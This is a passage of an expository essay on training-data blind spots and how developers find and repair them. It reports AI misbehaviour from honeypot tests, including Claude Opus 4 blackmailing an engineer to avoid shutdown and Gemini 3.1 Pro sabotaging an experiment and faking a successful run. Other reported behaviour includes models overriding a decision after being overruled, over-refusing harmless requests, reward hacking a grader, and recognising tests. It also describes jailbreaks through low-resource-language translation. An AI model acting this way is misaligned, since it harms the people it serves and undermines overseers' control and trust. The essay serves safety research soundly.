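The left side grows in proportion to the number of examples and the right side grows much more slowly, so the accurate solution eventually becomes the preferred one, though for rare events this can take many examples. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains an ambulance, and telling ambulances from vans lowers the loss by 1 on each of those scenes, or by 0.001 on average across all scenes. If the extra complexity is 5, treating all large vehicles alike remains preferred until the developer has labelled about 54,500 scenes, of which about 55 contain ambulances.

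I made up these numbers, and ordinary training only roughly resembles Bayesian inference. But the formula gives a reason a model might ignore a distinction that appears in only a handful of its labels.

Many early examples of underdetermination came from medical imaging. Researchers in that field use the term "hidden stratification" when a dataset contains distinct groups of patients that its labels don't separate. Earlier studies found that chest X-ray models performed differently depending on whether the image showed a chest drain or a breathing tube. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can find many collapsed lungs by looking for drains, but it would do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such failures don't always match the patient data available to developers.

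Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, measured how much variation in a model's accuracy recorded patient traits can miss. They trained a network to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, and tested it on 22,281 of them. When they grouped the test images by recorded traits such as age, race and body mass index, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. When an algorithm instead grouped the images into 15 clusters, using the network's own predictions and features from a general-purpose image model, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%.

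The 61% accuracy is less alarming than it looks. Because the algorithm used the network's predictions, it produced a cluster in which the network had called almost every heart enlarged. About 61% of the hearts in that cluster were enlarged, so accuracy had to be about 61%.

A cluster made up largely of men with a high body mass index is more worrying. The network was 89% accurate there, slightly above its overall 87%, but it found only about 10% (±10 points) of the enlarged hearts. Few patients in the cluster had the condition, so missing most of them barely affected accuracy. Comparing results by sex alone would not have revealed the problem, because the network found 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women.

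Having more examples of a group did not guarantee better results either. The network found 59% of enlarged hearts in back-to-front X-rays and 46% in front-to-back X-rays, although the test set contained over five times as many front-to-back X-rays. The front-to-back view magnifies the heart's outline, which makes enlargement harder to judge.

### Repeating the training

One way to test whether another rule would have fitted the labels equally well is to train again on the same data and see what changes. This is more direct than looking at uneven performance in a single network, which doesn't prove that such a rule exists.

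In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared failures across language models of 1 billion parameters. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two separate safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They gave each of the 150 final models 3,212 harmful requests written to get past safeguards, repeating each request 20 times, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse it. A correlation of 1 between two models' failure rates would mean that both fail on the same requests.

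| What differs between the two models | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 |
| Safety examples used in fine-tuning, with the same pretraining run | 0.558 |

Repeating the pretraining changed which requests the model failed on, even with the same data and safety training. When Chang and colleagues reran one pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order, the correlation between the two runs was only 0.844, because the arithmetic on graphics processors varies slightly each time.

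Replacing the safety data changed the pattern more than repeating the pretraining did. Chang and colleagues replaced 110,800 safety examples, about 13% of the fine-tuning data, with the same number from other public datasets. Almost all of the drop in correlation came from test requests drawn from the same collection as some of the removed examples. The correlation was 0.390 on those requests and 0.821 on the others. This suggests that safety examples strongly affect how a model handles similar requests but have much less effect on others.

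The closest examples don't necessarily make a model safest. Chang and colleagues expected the models to fail more often with those examples removed, but the failure rate fell from 49% to 25%, as measured by an automatic judge that tends to overcount failures. The comparison used three pretraining runs and one replacement dataset, so another replacement might give quite different numbers.

### Abilities can reach further than safety training

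A model learns its abilities from broad pretraining and its safety behaviour from a much smaller set of examples. Chang and colleagues' models, for instance, were pretrained on 100 billion tokens and fine-tuned on 110,800 safety examples. A model can therefore be competent in a situation but fail to apply its safety training there, which researchers call mismatched generalisation. This can happen when a model switches between chat and agent tasks, as when Claude 4 reverted to its pretraining prior, or between languages.

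The best-known measurements compare languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of a set of harmful requests in English, but on 79% after the requests were translated into low-resource languages (those with little training text). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) also cites work from 2024 in which prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get any.

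Those figures are old, and I know of no equally clean comparison for the newest models, but the gap seems to persist. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 Indic languages and found that safety was consistently lower in languages with fewer resources. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone no longer defeats safeguards, but that using human translators raised the rate of harmful responses in isiXhosa and isiZulu by around 30%. This suggests that poor machine translation had made the gap look smaller than it was.

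The models may already have much of the knowledge they need. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that language models' internal activations partly separate harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, but that this separation often fails to trigger a refusal. Its method takes the signal for harmfulness from high-resource languages and adjusts how strongly that signal leads to refusal. This improved safety in the low-resource languages without changing the models' weights.

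*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reached a compatible result. Harmful requests in a low-resource language had similar internal representations whether they were translated literally or adapted to the local culture, but both kinds were only weakly connected to the representations the model uses for safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes the failures.

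Developers often try to make up for missing safety data in other languages by translating English data. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recent guard models cover 17 and 119 languages and rely heavily on machine translation. This is far cheaper than recruiting annotators for each language, but the translated data covers only harms that someone included in the English data, so it misses insults and scams that exist in one country and have no English equivalent.

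### Refusals that follow a template

Safety examples also tend to have very similar answers, and many begin with some version of "I'm sorry, but". A model can do well on such data by learning to give this kind of refusal whenever a request sounds alarming. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refused to answer "How can I smash my exam next week?"

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in three safety datasets. Distinct two-word sequences made up 4.8% of all two-word sequences in the answers of the most repetitive dataset, and 10.3% and 15.2% in the other two, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. The most repetitive dataset also had lower entropy than the ordinary data, at 9.2 bits per word instead of 12.1, which is equivalent to choosing each word from about 580 equally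 likely options instead of about 4,200.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested it on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model refused 63% of them after training with no safety data, 84% with 40% safety data, and 97% with only safety data. They attribute the increase to repetitive answers in the safety data.

I think their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because it varied the share of safety data and not the variety of the answers. A model may refuse more often as refusals become more common in training, even if every refusal is worded differently. The 63% is also strangely high for a model that had seen no safety data, so something else must be causing many of the refusals.

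Some of the refusals may even imitate examples in the training data. Liu and colleagues drew their safety examples from Tülu 3, an open collection that Chang and colleagues also used. Chang and colleagues counted 10,087 refusals of benign requests among its 110,800 safety examples. A better test would keep the number of refusals fixed, remove the mistaken ones, and vary only the wording.

A second experiment supports the idea that the model learned a cruder rule than it had to. Liu and colleagues trained on the same examples but added a penalty that discouraged the network from concentrating its internal variation in a few directions. False refusals fell by more than 35 percentage points, and the model still refused 98% of unsafe requests.

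### Answers that nobody compared

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because it searches for answers that score well and some answers score well by mistake. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000. If the language model writes a single answer, this will almost never matter. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and the developer will probably keep an overrated one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

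Reinforcement learning also changes the answers that the reward model has to judge. People compare answers that the language model wrote before this training, and its later answers become less and less like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the early answers may not solve this problem. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the early answers is generally not the one that best fits the later answers.

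In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the resulting failure during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions, and GPT-4o mini graded each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 separate questions, using criteria written by physicians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, which was too expensive for grading every answer in training.

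Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Many of the criteria were generic, such as whether an answer was "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary.

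If the stronger judge were only stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall while the other judge's rose. Because no person graded the answers, we can't rule out that the stronger judge became less accurate as they changed. The grader was also a language model with a list of criteria, not a reward model trained on preference data, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same rise and fall with reward models in 2023.

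Developers can try to correct for the drift without buying new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model was more likely to write. This is the same correction as weighting examples by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ when the deployment distribution shifts. In a summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model used in place of human judges.

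However, the weighting may account for little of the gain. The method also changed a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and in a smaller test that change alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep the estimates stable, so a weight of a million becomes about 1.01.

Buying more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the developer can only expect it to be average. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the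 expected improvement over an average answer is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

The highest of $2pM$ random draws grows at roughly this rate with the number of draws. The independence assumption is harsh, because a reward model is meant to generalise to answers that people haven't compared. But growth was similarly slow in an experiment with real reward models. Aouad and colleagues again used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best improvement closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

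If the improvement were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%. Doubling the improvement achieved with 600 comparisons would take 130 billion comparisons, or about $170 billion at $1.30 each.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that new comparisons of the model's current answers should help more than additional comparisons of old ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows reward hacking, but that each round helps less than the last.

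Training on an imperfect reward doesn't always make a model worse. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The effect depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the answers that training makes more common.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that, on average, did not overstate a model's accuracy. A judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on those estimates for 100 steps. Over 25,600 answers per run, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy. This is encouraging, but the tasks had definite right answers, and 100 steps may be too few to reveal a problem. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the decline began only after about 240 steps.

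### Does scale remove the problem?

The main argument against worrying about coverage is that larger models with broader pretraining need fewer examples to work out what developers want. Research on low-resource languages provides some of the best evidence for this. If a model can already recognise a harmful request in isiZulu, developers may need only a small adjustment, rather than thousands of new labels, to make it refuse.

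Larger models also failed less often in Chang and colleagues' experiments. With the same safety data, the average failure rate was 78% for models with 150 million parameters, 70% at 300 million and 49% at 1 billion. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge's scores fell least for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters. Late in training, its scores on medical questions were 10% below their peak, while those of two smaller models were 17% and 18% below. On science questions, the drop was 25% for the largest model and 34% and 32% for the smaller ones.

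But the same experiments suggest that data still matter a great deal. Replacing the safety examples in the 1-billion-parameter models cut the failure rate by 24 points, slightly more than increasing model size from 300 million to 1 billion parameters did. Failures were only slightly more predictable in larger models. The correlation between separate pretraining runs was 0.784 for the smallest models and 0.814 for the largest.

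All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the trends may not continue at larger scale. I suspect scale helps most when the right behaviour follows from something the model learned in pretraining, such as what makes a request harmful. It should help less when pretraining text doesn't settle what the developers want. For example, if a very capable agent finds a colleague's medical letter while filing expenses, mentioning it and staying silent might both seem reasonable, so someone still has to tell the agent which the developers prefer.

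A larger model may need fewer labels for each kind of situation, but people also give more capable models more varied work. If they give a model week-long projects instead of single questions, it will encounter many more kinds of situations.

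## What happened when safety training covered chat but not agents?

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models in 2025, nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk. The models then sometimes behaved badly in simulated jobs where they could take actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the bad behavior to this gap in their training and compared several ways of closing it.

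The failure appeared in what researchers call honeypots, fictional scenarios that test agents by tempting them to do something wrong. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email and learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown, object through normal channels or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4, the most capable model in its family, chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. Two other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

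Models from many other developers also failed these tests. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the 2025 study that introduced the blackmail scenario, reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the bad behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other abilities, such as programming, might have taught habits that carried over badly. Or the safety training might not have covered agent tasks, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior in them.

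They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction in which an AI fights to survive. In their account, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the AI was named Claude, and much more often when it had another name. This is some evidence that safety training attached good behaviour to a character called Claude without changing the model's general expectations about AIs.

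Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, none written to resemble the tests. They then gave this model and a comparison model the same general chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

Anthropic also ran a smaller version of the safety training by itself and reports that the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early. If the training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

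The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. The reinforcement learning runs that Kutasov and colleagues describe used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they didn't test how a large amount of programming practice affects a model. A successful repair doesn't establish the cause either, because stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail even if programming tasks had caused it.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the gap more directly by changing the training situations while keeping the requests the same. In the original situations, a user asked for something harmful or tried to get past the safeguards, usually with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or a short one. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful, and the model was always talking to a person. Even so, models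 trained on a mixture of both versions improved faster on the honeypots than models trained on the original version alone.

Kutasov and colleagues describe the gain as small but significant. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It does suggest that part of the problem was superficial, since the model had learned to behave well in situations that looked like chat, and adding tools was enough to make a situation look different.

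### Training on the test

The obvious fix was to train the model on scenarios like the ones it had failed. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI had not used the unethical method. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypots from 22% to 15%.

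That is a small improvement from 10,000 correct demonstrations of almost exactly the right situation. Selecting transcripts with the preference model (reward model) from Claude's own training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

The researchers got much better results by changing the answers. They generated the new answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example that the AI thinks carefully about its role and strongly opposes deception, and removed the instruction before training. The AI refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but explained its refusal at greater length in the new set. In one case, an AI working for a security team could have falsified performance figures. It reasoned that this would be deception, noted that the measure was unfair, and planned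 to argue for changing it through proper channels.

Training on these answers cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on 85 million tokens of them cut it to about 1%. The differences between datasets were similar when each contained 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain those differences.

However, the low scores were misleading, because training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader, separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on this kind of scenario. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive this training.

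Suppose, for example, that an agent might face 100 kinds of dilemma, and a model misbehaves in 22% of runs on each. The developer knows about only three of them and uses those for both training and testing. Training lowers the rate on those three to 1% but leaves the other 97 unchanged, so the average over all 100 is still 21.4%. Before training, the test results accurately reflected the model's behavior on the other 97 kinds. By training on the test dilemmas, the developer lost its only warning of the remaining misbehavior.

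Kutasov and colleagues recommend direct training for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one specific trick for getting past safeguards, but they regard blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

Of the repairs tested, the most efficient used "difficult advice" data, in which a user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks Claude what to do. The user usually has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

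In one example, which Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, the user is responsible for the computer security of a power grid. The grid's rules require a person to approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now move faster than the approvals, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests allowing automatic responses that are easy to reverse, and asks whether approvals could be faster.

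Claude produced this data in six steps:

1. It divided Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why, into sections.
2. For each section, it invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed the message and rewrote it to sound more natural.
5. It answered, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
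6. It reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, the same level that 85 million tokens of honeypot data achieved. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the broad assessment, where the honeypot data had little effect.

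| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, with plain refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Advice about dilemmas alone was therefore not enough, and nearly all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite.

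Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models need to learn why an action is right. That is plausible, but rewriting the answers may also have made them more cautious, more specific or more consistent with each other, and any of these changes could have helped. The temporary instructions in the honeypot experiment also combined two changes, because they told the AI what to value and encouraged it to reason. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice fixed and delete only the reasons.

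The power-grid conversation is roughly 1,200 tokens long, so 3 million tokens is about 2,500 conversations of that length. If specialists had written them at $270 each, the price of a three-hour task, they would have cost about $675,000. A leading lab could easily have paid that, so cost alone doesn't explain the original gap. Nobody knew that this was the data to buy. Chat-based training had been good enough while people used the models mainly for chat.

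### Teaching the constitution through documents

Advice data still teaches by example. Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the model the principles directly, by training it on documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, split them into several thousand subtypes, then drafted, rewrote and scored the documents. The model trained on them as plain text, as it would in pretraining.

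Plain documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same information written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat data mostly teaches them how to use those facts. Question-and-answer data about an unfamiliar subject might also teach the assistant to make things up. The researchers say they don't fully understand why documents worked better.

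Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, cut it from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with the 22% and 1% above because they measure only blackmail and start from a base model with some general chat training, which behaved much worse than the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

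About 12,000 of the stories had little to do with AI safety. They showed an AI handling difficult conversations with what the researchers call good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries or dealing calmly with its own mistakes. Adding these stories, 30 million tokens in total, reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

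The improvements also persisted through some reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four on tasks aimed at harmlessness. According to Anthropic, the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned throughout. This was a fairly easy test, since the tasks rewarded the same behaviour that the documents encouraged.

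After document training, models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, a sign that they had not fully learned what the documents taught. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Model Spec Midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on open models, using the documents in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec, like a constitution, is a developer's description of how its model should behave.

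In their first experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on identical examples of an assistant that prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The preferences were consistent with a liking for affordable things and with a liking for American things. Before this training, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to patriotism. The first copy went on to favour affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had determined which of several possible rules each copy learned from the same examples.

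Li and colleagues then studied agents that could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges without tools, so they had roughly the same gap as Claude 4's safety training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

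Neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to this result. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same level of safety. But with up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got close to zero without the documents. The documents seem to help most when demonstrations are scarce, although both methods had reached the limit of what this test can measure.

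Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both longer versions made the models safer than the bare rules did. The two longer versions differed more in how often a model twisted its own policy to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

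This comparison is better controlled than the experiments on Claude because the longer specs were the same length and the training datasets were the same size. It isn't independent confirmation, though, since Kutasov and two of his co-authors on the Claude research also worked on it.

### Tests by other groups

Google DeepMind adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. It trained the model on advice-style conversations and tested it on agent tasks, in long conversations with a simulated user with delusions, and against an automated auditor that increased the pressure over five turns. Training on the conversations improved every safety measure to some degree. Training on documents improved most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers also found that reviewing and rewriting the answers was probably the most important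 step, which agrees with the result of leaving out step 6.

They also ran into a new problem when teaching the model to ask for clarification of vague requests. They generated many examples of it doing so, and each was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Conversations written to fill a gap can easily leave out the ordinary cases in which the model shouldn't use the new behavior.

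Outside evidence on training with documents alone is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding text about well-behaved AIs to pretraining improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used that paper's documents to train a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that chose well, and another on the same amount about AIs that chose badly. After later training on reasoning, mathematics and programming, both copies performed about as well on agent tests as a third copy trained on neither set.

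On a blackmail test without tools, both sets of documents helped, but the ones about good AIs helped more. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may make a model more sensitive to it. The fact that both sets helped is some evidence against the theory that stories work by showing AIs behaving well. However, the experiment deliberately left out safety training, and Li and colleagues had found that documents work best when followed by training on demonstrations.

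The most serious challenge comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which uses an invented shipping business where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were first trained on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing work fairly, regardless of price, and then on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest option also followed the charter. When the two later conflicted, a model with 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time.

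Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

They also tested whether documents could cover rules that the demonstrations left out. The demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement was smaller when the documents only described those two clauses, without worked examples. In a second setting, with an invented version of the programming language Python, compliance with the rules missing from the demonstrations fell during fine-tuning.

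Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an artificial world, and Anthropic's methods may be better than the public ones that Baines and colleagues copied. But the 2% result matters for any real model, because post-training includes huge numbers of tasks that reward getting a result, and some of them will reward it at the expense of a principle. The Claude experiments on persistence did not include such conflicts. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks encourage cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that document training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to exploit rewards.

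Another group's comparison of rules and reasons had worse results for both. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and gave them agent scenarios like the original ones. Two versions trained on rules took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of runs, compared with 3.7% for a version trained on values. Without this training, the model's rate was 2.4%, which is not reliably different from 3.7%. Explaining the values seems to have avoided harm that the rules caused, but it didn't make this model safer.

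Another option besides documents is to reward good conduct in realistic scenarios. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that this also improved behaviour outside the areas covered in training.

### Did the models recognise the tests?

Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. But a model can get a perfect score on a honeypot by detecting that it is being tested. The original study found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

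A model's written output may understate its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes translating a model's internal activity into sentences. In blackmail tests where Claude behaved well and mentioned no suspicion, the translations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Signs of the same suspicion appeared in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions during programming and on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The translations can be wrong, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between tests and real use is harder to dismiss.

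Later models may also have read about the blackmail scenario, which received a lot of publicity. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before the study came out. The advice data is also less open to the objection than the honeypot data. Thousands of artificial temptations could teach a model what a test looks like, but it is hard to see how a conversation about a power grid would. The advice data could still make a model more alert to ethical problems in general, and perhaps to tests as well.

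The old scenarios no longer distinguish between training methods. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with small or mid-sized models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None took the harmful action, though there were only three runs for each combination. Because models from companies that may never have used Anthropic's repairs also passed, we can't be very confident that those repairs explain Claude's perfect score.

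Models do fail in some new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model is in charge of experiments at a fictional AI lab. The team is about to remove an AI's ability to report on its own internal states, and the project lead has overruled the model's objection on the AI's behalf. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11, for example by feeding the program a file of zeros and reporting a successful run.

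Five Claude models released after the repairs took the same test 20 times each. They blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 39 of the 100 runs, and told the team every time. The count ranged from 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce failures and had refined this one partly against Claude Opus 4.5. The models were acting on an ethical objection, not protecting themselves as in the blackmail test. Advice about dilemmas may have taught them to recognise such an objection, but it had not reliably taught them to leave the decision to the people in charge.

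## How are blind spots found?

Ordinary tests miss most blind spots because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. To find a blind spot, a developer has to try the system on inputs missing from the training data, and a person or program has to notice the errors. Researchers have tried paying people to hunt for errors, using algorithms to choose which cases people check, learning from people's corrections, using one language model to test another, and flagging inputs that look unlike the training data.

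### Why a held-out test set is not enough

Developers usually collect one body of data, set part of it aside at random and measure the model's accuracy on that part after training. This held-out test set shows whether the model can handle new examples of the kinds it trained on, but not how it handles anything the original collection lacked. For example, if all the dogs in a collection of photographs are black and none of the cats are, a model that tells them apart by colour alone gets a perfect score on the test set.

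A held-out test relies on the closed-world assumption that training, test and real-world data all follow the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. It might fail on a European sign because of how its developers set up the training, on a rare European sign because few training images show it, or on a Chinese sign because nobody planned for one. The test can reveal the first failure, but it will contain few or no examples of the rare sign and none of the Chinese one.

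Test sets can also be too easy. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) point out in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* that many consist largely of clear cases, such as photographs with an obvious subject, and leave out the ambiguous scenes that come up in use.

Fresh data from deployment solves the problem of the shared source but not that of cost, because random checks find few rare errors. The standard shortcut is to check more of the cases where the model has low confidence. This finds more errors, but mostly ones that were already predictable from the model's uncertainty.

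### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a paid game called Beat the Machine. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted the addresses of web pages they thought a hate-speech classifier would mislabel. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error.

The first version worked badly because workers had to wait minutes or hours for other people to judge their submissions, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. Attenberg and colleagues then showed them the classifier's decision immediately. But the error that mattered was hate speech wrongly passed as harmless, and workers discovered that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech were much easier to find. Some submitted random web addresses and claimed that the classifier was wrong.

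The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and scaled the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for finding an error the classifier made with complete confidence, and less for one it made with 75% confidence. Workers also earned a small bonus for finding a case the classifier got right with low confidence.

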